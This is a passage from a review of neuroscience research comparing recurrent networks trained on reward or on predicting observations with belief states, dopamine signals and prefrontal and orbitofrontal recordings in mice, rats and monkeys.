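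Information the network discards can become important when the animal's goal changes. Hennig and colleagues point out that a full belief is sufficient for any task in the same environment, such as finding water when thirsty and food when hungry. If only the first state in the example leads to water, a thirsty animal needs the weights (1, 0, 0), and the two beliefs have values of 0.5 and 0.2. An animal with the full belief would only have to learn these new weights. A network that had merged the two beliefs would first have to change its recurrent weights, because its activity no longer distinguishes them.

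The smallest networks had a low R² partly because of a limit of the measure. A linear readout of two units can vary in only two directions, so it can't follow 25 probabilities that change in many. The memory test does not depend on the number of units in this way, and even the two-unit networks passed it, with longer memories for odor than for reward.

### How much an untrained network can do

The scores before training suggest that some of the resemblance to beliefs does not come from learning the task. To test how much of this resemblance a random network could produce, Hennig and colleagues built reservoir versions of the value network, in which learning changed only the value weights w. They varied the overall strength of the random recurrent weights, which controls how long an input keeps affecting the network's activity.

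With suitable settings, the reservoirs predicted value nearly as well as the fully trained networks and reproduced the dopamine patterns. Linear decoders could also read out the beliefs and identify the true state. An odor sets off activity in a random network that keeps changing for a long time, so every moment after the odor has its own pattern. A fitted readout can assign the appropriate value or belief to each pattern.

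In the memory test, activity in the best reservoirs took around 200 steps, or about 40 seconds, to return to its fixed point after an odor, while the Task 2 belief returns after 15 steps. Traces of rewards lasted just as long as those of odors. A reservoir thus retains its inputs for a time that depends on its random weights, regardless of how long those inputs remain relevant.

The dynamics are therefore better evidence than decoding, but the measure that most reliably separated trained from untrained networks is coarse. A longer memory for odors than for rewards shows that a network's activity has adapted to the timing of the task, but a network could have this property without accurately representing the probability of each state.

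### Unannounced rewards

The value network had reproduced results that were known before it was built. *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a new experiment, in which the difficult part of the task is the interval between trials. Mice learned that odor A led to water with probability 0.75 and that odor B led to nothing. The other 40% of trials were blank, with neither odor nor water. One group of mice then began to receive water on these blank trials, with probability 0.75 and no warning. Another group received the same extra water, but after a third odor, C.

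Many theories of learning hold that animals respond to contingency, the difference a cue makes to the chance of a reward. For odor A, this difference was initially 0.75 − 0 = 0.75. With the extra water, the chance of a reward on trials without odor A rose to 0.5, because two thirds of those trials now had a 0.75 chance of giving water. The contingency fell to 0.25 in both groups, but only the mice that received unannounced water licked less in response to odor A. Dopamine signals in the ventral striatum, an area that receives much of the dopamine neurons' output, also weakened much more in that group.

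Prediction errors can explain the difference if the learner also assigns a value to the interval between trials. No reward arrives at the moment of the odor, so the error at that moment is

δ = γV(after odor A) − V(before odor A)

Unannounced water can come at any time, so the moment before the odor has a higher value and the odor produces a smaller prediction error. When odor C announces the water, the next reward is always at least an odor and a delay away, so the value of waiting rises less. Qian and colleagues matched the data best with a belief model that has two states between trials, an early "wait" state and a later state in which the next trial may start at any moment.

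They then trained value networks of up to 50 units on the original task and retrained them on one of the two versions with extra water. The networks reproduced the dopamine results without being given these states. As in the earlier work, larger networks had more belief-like activity. After retraining with unannounced water, the activity took longer to return to its fixed point between trials. In every network that correctly predicted the weaker response to odor A, a linear readout of the "wait" state reached an R² of at least 0.57. In the other versions, the networks represented the interval between trials fairly uniformly.

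The networks therefore distinguished early from late waiting when the difference affected reward. But their activity after odor C followed nearly the same path as after odor A. Qian and colleagues describe this as generalization. The three-state example would also lead us to expect it, because the two odors predicted the same reward after the same delay. A network with a complete record of what had happened would have represented the two odors differently.

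These results also bear on a dispute about dopamine's role. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed that dopamine supports causal learning rather than conveying the prediction error of reinforcement learning, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news outlet. Their model, ANCCR, first works backward from a reward to the cues that preceded it. Qian and colleagues tried about 21,000 settings of this model, and none reproduced the difference between announced and unannounced water. The commentary *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) describes the prediction-error theory as reaffirmed. The experiment strongly supports that theory against this rival, but it provides less evidence about how the brain produces the underlying states, because a hand-built belief model and a trained network explain the dopamine signals about equally well.

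### A learning rule that real synapses might use

Qian and colleagues concede that their training method is biologically implausible. Tsurumi, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Online reinforcement learning of state representation in recurrent network*, explain two of the problems. The correct change to a recurrent weight depends on how much the unit it affects contributes to value, which in turn depends on the readout weights w. If the recurrent network is in the cortex and the readout is in the striatum, those weights are not available at a cortical synapse. The second problem, which Song and colleagues conceded, is that the algorithm works backwards through earlier time steps.

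Tsurumi and colleagues replaced the inaccessible readout weights with fixed random numbers c and traced each effect back only one step. With activities between −0.5 and 0.5, the weight A_ij from unit j to unit i changes by

ΔA_ij = η δ_t c_i (0.5 + z_i(t)) (0.5 − z_i(t)) z_j(t−1)

The two brackets together measure how sensitive unit i is to its input at that moment. Every other term is either available locally or, like the prediction error δ_t, a signal that dopamine could broadcast. The random numbers in c work because learning aligns the readout w with them. A positive prediction error moves w towards the current activity, and the rule above pushes the activity towards c when the same situation returns, so over many trials the direction of w becomes more similar to that of c.

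Using this rule, networks of 5 to 40 units learned to predict a reward that came three steps after a cue. On average they did about as well as networks that used the true readout weights, and better than untrained ones. Tsurumi and colleagues also simulated simplified versions of the two odor tasks, in which the reward came either two or four steps after the cue. In the second task, the reward was omitted on 40% of trials. Networks of 12 units reproduced both dopamine trends, though the effect was small in the task without omissions. Untrained networks of the same size did not reproduce the trends well, whereas the larger and more carefully prepared reservoirs of Hennig and colleagues did.

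These results make it somewhat more plausible that dopamine could train the prefrontal cortex as the meta-RL theory proposes, because they show that a broadcast prediction error can shape a recurrent network without a separately calculated signal for every weight. But the delays were only a few steps long, and errors grew as the delays increased. A meta-RL network has to learn to remember outcomes over many trials, which is much harder.

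### Is there a value network in the cortex?

The brain data that the value networks reproduced in these studies all came from the dopamine system. Researchers can compare the networks' prediction error with dopamine, but dopamine is at least one step removed from the activity that is supposed to contain the belief. This matters because the reservoirs also matched the dopamine patterns, even though their activity changed in quite a different way.

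Hennig and colleagues therefore predicted that if a cortical area works like a trained value network, an odor should affect its activity for longer in Task 1 than in Task 2, and for longer than a reward does. If the area works more like a reservoir, its responses should last about equally long in both tasks and after both kinds of event. An experimenter could test these predictions with recordings from the cortex, without fitting a decoder for beliefs.

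Hennig and colleagues did not assign their network to a particular brain area, and there is reason to doubt that a single area would fit. In *Medial prefrontal cortex shapes dopamine reward prediction errors under state uncertainty*, Starkweather, Gershman and Uchida (2018) inactivated the medial prefrontal cortex in mice performing the same two odor tasks. Dopamine responses in Task 2 came to resemble those in Task 1, as if the mice no longer considered that the reward might not come, but their sense of when a reward was due remained intact. Hennig and colleagues acknowledge that their single-layer network cannot reproduce this separation, because it handles uncertainty about timing and omission together.

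In a master's thesis from the laboratory that ran the odor experiments, *Towards the neural basis of belief state computation in the dopamine system*, Benquet (2022) took a first look at such recordings from the OFC, in mice doing Task 1. Individual neurons responded to particular events or at particular times after the odor, so the population's activity tracked elapsed time. Units in the value network developed similar tuning to time. Benquet also fitted a model of how the population's activity changes from moment to moment. The model had two stable points, one for the wait for a reward and one for the interval between trials, which Benquet compared with two fixed points in a network trained to predict value.

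The resemblance is only suggestive. Of the 12 networks that Hennig and colleagues trained on Task 1, only two had a fixed point for the wait as well as one for the interval, and the task's beliefs are compatible with one fixed point or two. The fits to OFC activity also varied, and the thesis includes other fits with no stable point for the wait and some in which the stable points form a line. Most importantly, the odor and the reward in Task 1 always reveal whether the mouse is waiting for a reward or for the next trial, so activity that only followed these two events would distinguish the two states without inference. Benquet deferred the task with omissions to later work. Recordings during that task could also examine Benquet's suggestion that the OFC represents the possible states in detail while the medial prefrontal cortex tracks their probabilities.

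## Does learning to predict observations give a better state code than learning from reward alone?

The value networks learned from a single number per time step, the reward prediction error. A network can also learn by predicting what it will observe next, which gives it an error for every light, tone or drop of water it failed to predict. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, propose that the cortex learns to track hidden task states this way, while dopamine trains the basal ganglia to act on them. They proposed this after finding that rewards strongly affected the choices of mice, but apparently not through dopamine.

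### Rewards that change choices without dopamine

The mice did the simpler version of the two-step task, with the usual probabilities (80% common transitions, rewards with probability 0.8 or 0.2). They poked a left or a right port, which led to an upper or a lower port where they might get water. The hidden task state was which of the upper and lower ports was more likely to give water, except in neutral blocks, where both gave it with probability 0.5.

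After a reward, the mice tended to repeat their first choice if the transition had been common and to switch if it had been rare. After a failure, the type of transition made almost no difference, even though a failure at the upper port is evidence for the lower one. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a Bayesian learner that does not register where a failure happened. For this learner, half of all trials fail whichever port is good, so a failure leaves its belief unchanged. A reward at the upper port is four times as likely when that port is good, so it can raise the learner's belief that the upper port is good from 0.50 to 0.80.

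A model-based learner with different learning rates for rewards and failures explained the choices about as well. But the two learners disagree about what a reward at the upper port does to the value of the lower one. The model-based learner does not lower that value, because it learns about each port separately. For the Bayesian learner, with a belief b that the upper port is good, the values are

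V(upper) = 0.8 b + 0.2 (1 − b)

V(lower) = 0.2 b + 0.8 (1 − b)

When b rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the upper port's value rises from 0.50 to 0.68 and the lower port's value falls to 0.32. Dopamine recordings showed this fall. After a reward at one port, the dopamine response was weaker if the next trial led to the other port.

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues then used light to activate dopamine neurons in seven other mice on a quarter of trials. Activation just after the first choice made the mice more likely to repeat it. Activation at the outcome, when dopamine normally responds most strongly, did not affect the next choice. Inhibiting dopamine neurons at the outcome in another seven mice had no effect on the next choice either. The light was effective, since mice poked a port just to receive the stimulation, and inhibition discouraged an action in a simpler task.

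With so few animals, a non-significant result could mean that the experiment missed an effect. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are under two hypotheses. One hypothesis was that activation had an effect somewhere between zero and that of a natural reward, and the other was that it had no effect. The Bayes factor was 0.048, so the data were about 21 times as likely if activation had no effect. For inhibition, the factor was 0.062, or about 16 to 1 in favor of no effect.

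This result counts against one part of the prefrontal meta-RL theory. Wang and colleagues suggested that dopamine can inform the prefrontal network about recent rewards. If dopamine were the network's main source of this information, activating dopamine at the outcome should have worked like a reward. The mice presumably learned about the outcome from the water and the sound that announced it.

### A cortex that predicts and basal ganglia that learn from reward

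In Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' model, a recurrent network of 16 gated units represents the frontal cortex. At every step, it receives the previous action and an observation, such as "upper port lit" or "reward at the upper port". Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between each observation and the network's prediction of it. Reward affects this training only as one of the observations.

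Learning to predict observations leads the network to track the hidden task state because rewards depend on that state. Which second-step port lights up depends only on the choice and the fixed 80% probability, so the weights can store what the network needs to predict it. Whether the port gives water also depends on which port is currently good. Without information from earlier trials, the network can do no better than predict a reward with probability 0.5, for an average squared error of 0.25. With information about which port is good, it can predict 0.8 or 0.2 and lower the error to 0.16. Training therefore favors activity that carries past outcomes forward. The trained network's activity tracked the good port even at the first choice, when the next observation does not depend on which port is good, because the information has to last until the outcome.

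A feedforward network with ten units in its middle layer represents the basal ganglia. It receives the current observation and the cortical activity, then estimates value and gives a probability for each action. It learns by the same actor-critic method as the meta-RL networks, but its errors never change the cortical weights. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues trained the model for 500 episodes of up to 100 trials and kept the weights fixed during their main tests.

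The model learned to choose the option that usually led to the good port. At first it responded to failures as strongly as to rewards. The researchers then replaced the cortical input with zeros at every unrewarded step, which hid where a failure had happened. With this change, the model's choices showed the same asymmetry between rewards and failures as the mice's, and a reward at one port also lowered the model's value estimate for the other.

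Simulated activation of dopamine neurons changed the weights of the basal ganglia network as a positive prediction error would. Activation after the first choice, between left and right, strengthened the tendency to make the same choice, and the model repeated it more often. Activation at the outcome strengthened the tendency to poke the upper port when it was lit, which does not affect the next choice between left and right. A natural reward does affect that choice, because the cortical network receives it as input and its activity changes.

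The model explains how dopamine can carry a prediction error without causing a reward's effect on the next choice. However, the simulated result at the outcome depends on assuming that dopamine acts only on the basal ganglia. A network trained entirely on reward might behave the same way, since Wang and colleagues' networks also received rewards as inputs and adapted to reversals while their weights were frozen. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues did not train such a network for comparison. Their experiments are good evidence that dopamine does not produce the trial-to-trial effect of rewards, but they do not show what trained the cortex.

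Prediction has one practical advantage over reward as a training signal for the cortex. A cortex that predicts its own inputs can compute its errors without the readout weights in the striatum (part of the basal ganglia), which a cortical synapse cannot access. But like reward training, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' algorithm works backward through time, which is also biologically implausible.

### What each objective makes a network remember

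In the earlier example with three hidden states, the beliefs (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) both predicted a reward with probability 0.7, so a network trained on reward could merge them. Suppose that a tone always follows the first state and never follows the other two. A network trained to predict the tone should assign it a probability of 0.5 under the first belief and 0.2 under the second, so it must keep the two beliefs separate. The extra information could become useful if the animal's goal changed. But the network would also have to track things that never matter for reward, such as a lamp that flickers in a predictable pattern, which could use up a small network's capacity.

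Training on reward alone has another problem when an agent needs to seek information. Remembering a clue brings no reward until the agent can act on it, and the agent cannot learn to act on a clue that its network does not retain. A network trained only on reward therefore has to learn both at once. Learning to predict observations can teach the network to retain the clue first, if the clue helps predict later observations.

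The choice of what to predict is therefore crucial. If Blanco-Pozo and colleagues had trained their cortical network to predict only which second-step port would light up, it could have made the best possible predictions without tracking which port was good. A theoretical paper by Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), *Ontic state recovery through prediction*, expresses this limit in general terms. They define a system's state as the complete list of its responses to every measurement under consideration. A network receives some of these responses and learns a code from which it predicts others, the targets. They prove that

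L ≤ R ≤ ω(2L)

Here L is the smallest worst-case error that any readout of the code could achieve in predicting the targets, and R is the corresponding error in recovering the full state. The quantity ω(2L) is the largest possible difference between two states whose targets differ by at most 2L. Accurate prediction guarantees that the code preserves the state if the targets distinguish all the states well, but even perfect prediction (L = 0) does not guarantee this if two very different states have the same targets.

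The theorem limits what information a code can lose, but not how much unnecessary information it can contain. A network that stored every observation could predict as well as one that computed a belief, so researchers need a test that detects unnecessary information to tell them apart.

### Translating activity into beliefs and back

Suppose a spout is equally likely to be good or bad, and gives water with a fixed probability of 0.8 if good and 0.2 if bad. An animal tries it three times, and we record 1 for water and 0 for none. The history 110 multiplies the odds that the spout is good by 4, by 4 again and then by 1/4. The odds are now 4 to 1, so the belief that the spout is good is 0.8. The histories 101 and 011 give the same belief, because only the numbers of 1s and 0s matter.

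A network that only stores the three outcomes has not computed a belief, but a decoder can still read the correct belief from it without error, because each history corresponds to exactly one belief. The network represents the histories 110, 101 and 011 differently, even though all three give a belief of 0.8 and have the same implications for the future. The network's activity therefore cannot be recovered from the belief. The best guess is the average of the three patterns, (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), which has a mean squared error of 0.22 and is a pattern the network never produces.

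Whether a network should merge these histories depends on the task. In the earlier reversal task, where the good option changes with probability 0.05 after each trial, recent outcomes count for more. After three choices of the same option, the belief that it is the good one would be 0.66 for outcomes 110, 0.77 for 101 and 0.82 for 011, so a network that computed beliefs would distinguish the histories.

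Mikulik and colleagues turned this idea into a general test, using a concept from computer science called simulation. They treat both the network and the ideal Bayesian learner as machines with internal states. When a machine in state s receives an input x, it moves to a new state g(s, x) and produces an output f(s, x). Machine M simulates machine N if there is a translation φ from the states of N to those of M such that

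φ(g_N(s, x)) = g_M(φ(s), x)

f_N(s, x) = f_M(φ(s), x)

The first condition means that updating a state and then translating it gives the same result as translating it and then updating it. The second requires the two machines to produce the same output. In the example, the machine that tracks beliefs simulates the one that stores histories. If another drop of water follows 110, the stored history becomes 1101, which translates to a belief of 0.94. Updating the belief of 0.8 directly also gives 0.94. The machine that stores histories cannot simulate the one that tracks beliefs, because φ would have to translate a single belief into several histories. Mikulik and colleagues count two machines as computationally equivalent only if each simulates the other.

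Real networks never meet these conditions exactly, so Mikulik and colleagues measured how far they were from meeting them. They fitted a flexible function as the translation φ and calculated two errors in each direction. The state error is the mean squared difference between the translated states and the actual ones. The output error is how much a machine's predictions or rewards change when its outputs come from a translated state. Both are necessary because a network's activity can differ from the translated state in ways that don't affect what it does. Hennig and colleagues decoded beliefs from activity, which covers only one of the two directions.

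Mikulik and colleagues applied the test to 14 tasks. Four were bandits, and in the other ten the network only had to predict the next item in a random sequence, such as a series of coin flips. Translating activity into the ideal learner's state worked well, with low errors of both kinds, but translating in the opposite direction often gave a considerable output error. The researchers suspect that the networks kept more information than necessary. A network might have different activity after heads-tails-heads than after tails-heads-heads, although both leave the ideal learner in the same state, and nothing in the training encouraged it to merge the two. Most of these networks learned purely from prediction, so a predictive objective is evidently not enough to ensure a compact belief.

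### Predictive and reward-only agents on the same tasks

Kuo and colleagues used this test to compare the two objectives directly. Their predictive agent has a recurrent layer of 256 units that receives the current observation, the latest reward and the previous action. This layer feeds a narrow "bottleneck" of 4 to 16 units, which encodes the means and variances of a few numbers, m_t. Two small networks use m_t and the next action a_t to predict the next observation and the next reward. Training makes the following sum as large as possible:

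Σ_t { E[log p(o_{t+1} | m_t, a_t) + log p(r_{t+1} | m_t, a_t)] − 0.01 KL[q(m_t | h_t) ‖ q(m_{t−1} | h_{t−1})] }

The two logarithms are larger when the agent assigned higher probabilities to the observation and the reward that followed. In the last term, q(m_t | h_t) is the distribution of m_t after the history h_t, and KL measures how much it differs from the distribution one step earlier. This term therefore gives the agent a small penalty whenever it changes its estimate, which discourages changes that don't improve its predictions. Distinguishing 110 from 101 in the spout example would be such a change.

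A separate network learns from reward to choose actions from the bottleneck's activity. As in Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' model, its errors do not affect the recurrent layer. The reward-only agent has the same recurrent layer and bottleneck but does not predict observations or next rewards, and it learns all its weights by the actor-critic method. The predictive agent also predicts rewards. In the bandit tasks, rewards are all there is to predict, so the comparison is between predicting the next reward and learning to collect as much reward as possible.

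Kuo and colleagues chose six classes of task for which they could calculate the ideal beliefs and choices:

- a two-armed bandit with fixed reward probabilities;
- a bandit in which each arm switches independently between a better and a worse state;
- the Tiger task, in which opening one of two doors costs 100 points and opening the other earns 10, while listening for the tiger costs 1 point and gives its correct location with probability 0.8 or 0.7;
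- a version of the Tiger task in which the tiger changes places with probability 0.1 at each step;
- an "oracle" bandit, similar to the 11-option task described earlier, in which the eleventh arm pays little but reveals through the exact amount which of the other ten pays best;
- a cart that an agent steers toward a hidden goal at one end of a track, with noisy rewards that depend on its distance from the goal.

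The Tiger task shows why an accurate belief is valuable, since an agent that misjudges its uncertainty risks losing 100 points. Opening a door that hides the treasure with probability p earns 10p − 100(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.91. If the tiger never moves and listening is correct with probability 0.8, two matching reports give a belief of 0.94, which is enough. If listening is correct with probability 0.7, the agent needs three matching reports, which give a belief of 0.93.

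On most of the tasks, the reward-only and predictive agents both earned about as much as the ideal agent. Only the predictive agents came close to the optimum on the two hardest problems, the moving tiger with the less reliable reports and the oracle bandit. In the oracle bandit, the reward-only agents learned to consult the eleventh arm first but did not use its answer consistently. Wang and colleagues' networks had learned a similar task from reward alone, though Kuo and colleagues explain that the oracle's answer came in an easier format in that task.

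The table below gives the bottleneck's state errors in both directions, multiplied by 100. Lower values mean a better translation. Values can be compared only within a row, because each task has its own kind of belief.

| Task | Activity to belief: reward-only | Activity to belief: predictive | Belief to activity: reward-only | Belief to activity: predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bandit | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
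| Switching bandit (similar arms) | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| Fixed tiger, 0.8 accuracy | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
| Moving tiger, 0.8 accuracy | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Cart | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

In the two Tiger tasks in the table, beliefs were slightly easier to decode from the reward-only agents' activity, so decoding alone would have wrongly suggested that those agents had the better state code. The predictive agents did better only when activity was predicted from beliefs, which suggests that their activity contained less besides the belief. In the oracle bandit, the predictive agents did much better in both directions, and they also made better choices.

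Only the bottleneck of the predictive agents matched the beliefs closely. In both types of agent, the recurrent layer contained much information that could not be reconstructed from the belief. The error in reconstructing this layer's activity from the belief was lower for the predictive agents on some tasks (14.4 against 29.5 for the moving tiger with 0.8 accuracy) and higher on others (21.4 against 11.4 for the fixed bandit). But on every task in the table, it was more than twice the error for the predictive agents' bottleneck. The predictive agents thus seem to have kept a detailed record of the past in the recurrent layer and extracted a compact belief from it.

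### How much of the advantage comes from prediction?

Kuo and colleagues removed or changed parts of the predictive agent to find out which ones mattered. Removing the penalty for changing the estimate worsened the match with beliefs on most tasks, especially the oracle bandit, where the output error from belief to activity rose from 3.3 to 59.3 on the same scale. In some of the switching bandits, however, the match improved slightly. Training the recurrent layer on reward as well as predictions did not consistently improve the match. They conclude that prediction accounts for most of the benefit and that additional training on reward is unnecessary.

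The second conclusion is well supported for these tasks, but the first is less certain. The predictive agent also has a penalty on unnecessary changes, and Kuo and colleagues did not test a reward-only agent with the same penalty. Mikulik and colleagues' networks had a predictive objective without the penalty and apparently kept surplus information. Prediction may therefore make the network retain the relevant facts, while the penalty helps it discard the rest.

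Bottleneck size mattered less. In the oracle bandit, agents with only one or two bottleneck dimensions did poorly and matched beliefs badly. Once the bottleneck was large enough for the task, increasing it to as many as 32 dimensions did not reduce the match. The reward-only and predictive agents had bottlenecks of the same size, so a narrow layer alone cannot explain the difference between them.

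Kuo and colleagues also tested whether the more compact code helped when the task changed. They trained agents on the moving tiger with reports that were correct with probability 0.7, then tested them at 0.8 without further training. The predictive agents scored −15.9 on average, close to the optimum, while the reward-only agents scored −25.6. In the oracle bandit, agents trained first with the best arm always among arms 1 to 5, then with the best arm among arms 6 to 10. The predictive agents adapted significantly faster to the change.

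The first of these results is less impressive than it looks. The Tiger agents' returns discount each step by 5% relative to the one before, and an agent that only listened for 30 steps would score about −15.7 by this measure. Near-optimal behavior may therefore consist mostly of leaving the doors closed. The reward-only agents also fell well short of the optimum in the version they trained on, so their low score is not purely a failure to generalize. The oracle bandit result is better evidence that a good code helps an agent learn something new, although the reward-only agents had difficulty with that task too.

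All of these tasks are small because researchers have to be able to calculate the ideal beliefs. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer recommended the paper by Mikulik and colleagues but doubted that such tasks resemble important problems. Kuo and colleagues cover a wider range of tasks, including one with continuous movement, but none that requires an agent to discover many hidden task states.

### The missing comparison with the orbitofrontal cortex

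Neither study compared its network with recordings from the OFC. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' recurrent network represents the frontal cortex in general, and they tested it against choices and dopamine signals. They mention recordings showing that activity in the medial frontal and retrosplenial cortex tracks reward probabilities throughout the interval between trials, as their model requires. Kuo and colleagues compared their agents only with ideal beliefs.

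No one seems to have published a study yet that trains matched networks on prediction and on reward and tests which better resembles the OFC. Two newer papers come close. Chen and colleagues compare a network with recordings from macaque OFC, but they trained it on reward. *Understanding neural circuit principles for representation learning through joint-embedding predictive architectures* describes recurrent networks that learn by prediction, but compares them with the primary visual cortex.

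Suitable recordings exist. The public data from Schiereck and colleagues (2025), *The orbitofrontal cortex updates beliefs for state inference*, include recordings from several brain regions in expert and naive rats, and the choices rats made while the OFC was inactive. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* has rat recordings from a two-step task much like the one that Blanco-Pozo and colleagues modeled. Researchers would first have to decide which part of a network to compare with the OFC. In Kuo and colleagues' agents, the compact belief appeared in the bottleneck and not in the recurrent layer, so finding extra information about the past in OFC recordings would not rule out a predictive objective.

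A new experiment could separate the objectives more clearly with a hidden task state that affects observations but not rewards. In the two-step task, for example, the pitch of the sound that announces the outcome could switch between high and low every few dozen trials, regardless of which port is good. A network that predicts all its observations would have to remember the current pitch from one trial to the next, while a network trained on reward would gain nothing from remembering it. If OFC activity between trials distinguished high-pitch from low-pitch periods, this would favor the predictive account. If it reflected only which port was good, the OFC might learn from reward, or it might learn by predicting rewards and little else.

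## Does network activity change as recorded activity does when animals infer or deliberate?

Hennig and colleagues showed with their reservoirs that decoders can read the same belief from activity that behaves in quite different ways. Hattori and colleagues' value decoding in mouse OFC shows what information the activity contained but little about how it changed from moment to moment. A stricter comparison follows the activity over time to see whether it jumps when one observation settles a question, stays still while nothing new arrives, or moves back and forth between options during a choice. In the studies below, researchers trained their networks on tasks and did not fit them to recorded neurons, so fitting cannot explain a resemblance in how the activity changes.

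### Learning to reverse from a Bayesian teacher

Kim, Chow and Averbeck (2025), in *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, compared networks with recordings from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. Bartolo and Averbeck had recorded 573 to 1,023 neurons per session for an earlier study. In each block of 80 trials, the monkeys chose between two options, one rewarded with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. These probabilities swapped once, at an unpredictable trial near the middle of the block. The monkeys usually kept to one option and then switched abruptly, a few trials after the swap.

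The networks learned this behavior by supervised training instead of from reward. Each network first played a block of 24 trials. A Bayesian observer that knew the reward probabilities then used the whole block to estimate when the swap had happened. Suppose that A was the better option at first, and that a network chose A eight times with the outcomes 11011000, where 1 is a reward. The likelihood of a swap at a given trial is the product of one factor per outcome, which is 0.7 for a reward before that trial or a failure from that trial on, and 0.3 otherwise. A swap at trial 6 fits seven of the eight outcomes and a swap at trial 3 fits six, so trial 6 is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely. The network was then trained to choose A until about four trials after the estimated swap, and B from then on.

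Because the networks were trained to imitate this teacher, a code for the reversal is less surprising than it would be in networks that learned from reward alone. The teacher also estimated the reversal with hindsight. In the example, the first three outcomes (110) suggest a reversal at trial 3, and only later outcomes correct this. In the reviews published with the paper, one reviewer found it odd to train a network on an estimate that uses future outcomes. The delay of four trials reduces the problem, because by then an observer without hindsight has usually reached the same estimate. Kim and colleagues agree that training the networks on the task itself would be more natural, and they cite earlier work by Schaeffer and colleagues, whose networks behaved like a Bayesian observer without being trained to imitate one.

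### Still before the cue, moving after it

To find the code, Kim and colleagues used regression to measure how strongly each neuron's firing depended on several task variables, including the probability that a reversal had happened. The coefficients for this probability define a direction w_rev in the space of population activity. Projecting the activity y(t) onto this direction gives a single number at each moment:

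x_rev(t) = w_rev · y(t)

They did the same for the 40 networks they analyzed. In both monkeys and networks, x_rev generally rose after a failure and fell after a reward, and it peaked on the trial when the monkey or network switched. Kim and colleagues could predict its course over a block by starting with its value on the first trial and adding the average change for each later outcome. It therefore behaved like a running total of the evidence for a reversal.

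A network could store such a total on a line attractor, a continuous line of fixed points. Each outcome would push the activity along the line, and it would then stay there until the next outcome. If so, x_rev should not change within a trial until the outcome arrives.

The recordings agreed with this only at the start of a trial. Kim and colleagues measured stability by fitting the equation

z(t+1) = a z(t)

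to the deviations z of x_rev from its average over short intervals. Deviations shrink if a is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. The value was below 1 between 2.5 seconds and one second before the cues appeared, close to 1 while the monkey fixed its gaze on the center of the screen, and above 1 when the cues came on. At that point x_rev rose steeply, and it then fluctuated and slowly declined until the reward. A pure line attractor cannot account for this movement.

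x_rev kept the information as it moved. Kim and colleagues trained a regression model to predict the rest of the path of x_rev from its values early in the fixation period. The model's error averaged 13% of the path's amplitude, and it outperformed a model trained with shuffled starting values on 86% of test trials. A higher start tended to shift the whole path upward. The networks' paths also stayed in order during the trial. If the monkeys' paths had regularly crossed before the choice, x_rev at that moment could not have distinguished a likely reversal from an unlikely one, which would have counted against the proposed code.

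The networks resembled the monkeys less closely at the start of a trial. Their activity stayed steady before the choice, as the monkeys' did, only after Kim and colleagues added a fixation period during which the output had to stay at zero. The monkeys also had to hold still, so the addition is reasonable, but this part of the match depends on how the researchers set up the task. Kim and colleagues similarly point out that activity in the reversal network of Wang and colleagues could not change within a trial, because each trial lasted a single time step.

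### Pushing the activity in the network

To test whether the networks use w_rev, the direction that correlates with reversal probability, Kim and colleagues pushed the networks' activity along it, in the opposite direction or in a random direction for 50 milliseconds before a choice. Lowering x_rev on the trial of the switch delayed the switch, and raising it on earlier trials brought the switch forward. Stronger pushes had larger effects, and pushes in random directions had much smaller ones. This suggests that x_rev influences when the networks switch and is not just a by-product of their computation.

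In the monkeys, Kim and colleagues examined natural fluctuations in neural activity on the trial before the switch, rather than perturbing neurons in this way. When x_rev was higher than usual for that trial, the activity that encoded the monkey's choice preference was lower, with a slope of −0.34. The slope has the same sign as the effect in the networks, but this is a correlation, and they acknowledge that a causal test in the prefrontal cortex has yet to be done.

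The editors of *eLife* called Kim and colleagues' findings valuable and the evidence incomplete. The reviewers objected that a direction found by regression may not be the one along which the network computes the probability of a reversal. Researchers know the network's equations and could derive the direction from them instead. The reviewers also objected that Kim and colleagues aligned the trials to the point when the player switched. Almost any system's estimate of reversal probability would rise before that point and fall after it, so the peak is hardly evidence for a shared mechanism. Finally, the reviewers questioned the use of purely inhibitory units, which Kim and colleagues had chosen mainly to save computer memory.

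Kim and colleagues replied that the paths would not separate automatically, because the activity of hundreds of neurons could easily overlap when reduced to one number. This is a fair point, but any player that switches at sensible times must somehow keep weak and strong evidence apart. They also revised their original claim that the data contradicted a line attractor. The paper now proposes that activity starts each trial at a resting point and leaves it during the trial. However, they have shown only that these starting points are stable, not that together they form a line. They also describe the similarity between the paths of monkeys and networks but do not quantify it, as formal measures of dynamical similarity would.

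### One offer that settles the question

The most direct recordings of OFC activity during inference come from rats. In *Neural dynamics in the orbitofrontal cortex reveal cognitive strategies*, Schiereck, Pérez-Rivera and colleagues (2024) trained 349 rats to decide how long to wait for water. On each trial, a tone signaled an offer of 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 microliters. The water came after an unpredictable delay, except on 15% to 25% of trials, when it never came. A rat could give up at any time and start a new trial.

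The hidden task state was the type of block. Low blocks contained only the three smallest offers and high blocks only the three largest, while the mixed blocks between them contained all five. A rat misses out on more by waiting when the other offers are larger, so it should give up on 20 microliters sooner in a high block than in a low one. Expert rats did, waiting about 10% less on average.

A rat could produce this difference without inferring the block. It might simply judge each offer against recent ones, which Schiereck and colleagues model as

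wait_t = K R_t / (1 + α Σ R_{t−k})

Here R_t is the current offer on a logarithmic scale, K and α are constants, and the sum covers the previous 60 offers. A rat that infers the block would instead have a fixed estimate, for each block, of the reward lost by waiting. It would update its belief about the block with each offer and use the estimate for the most likely one.

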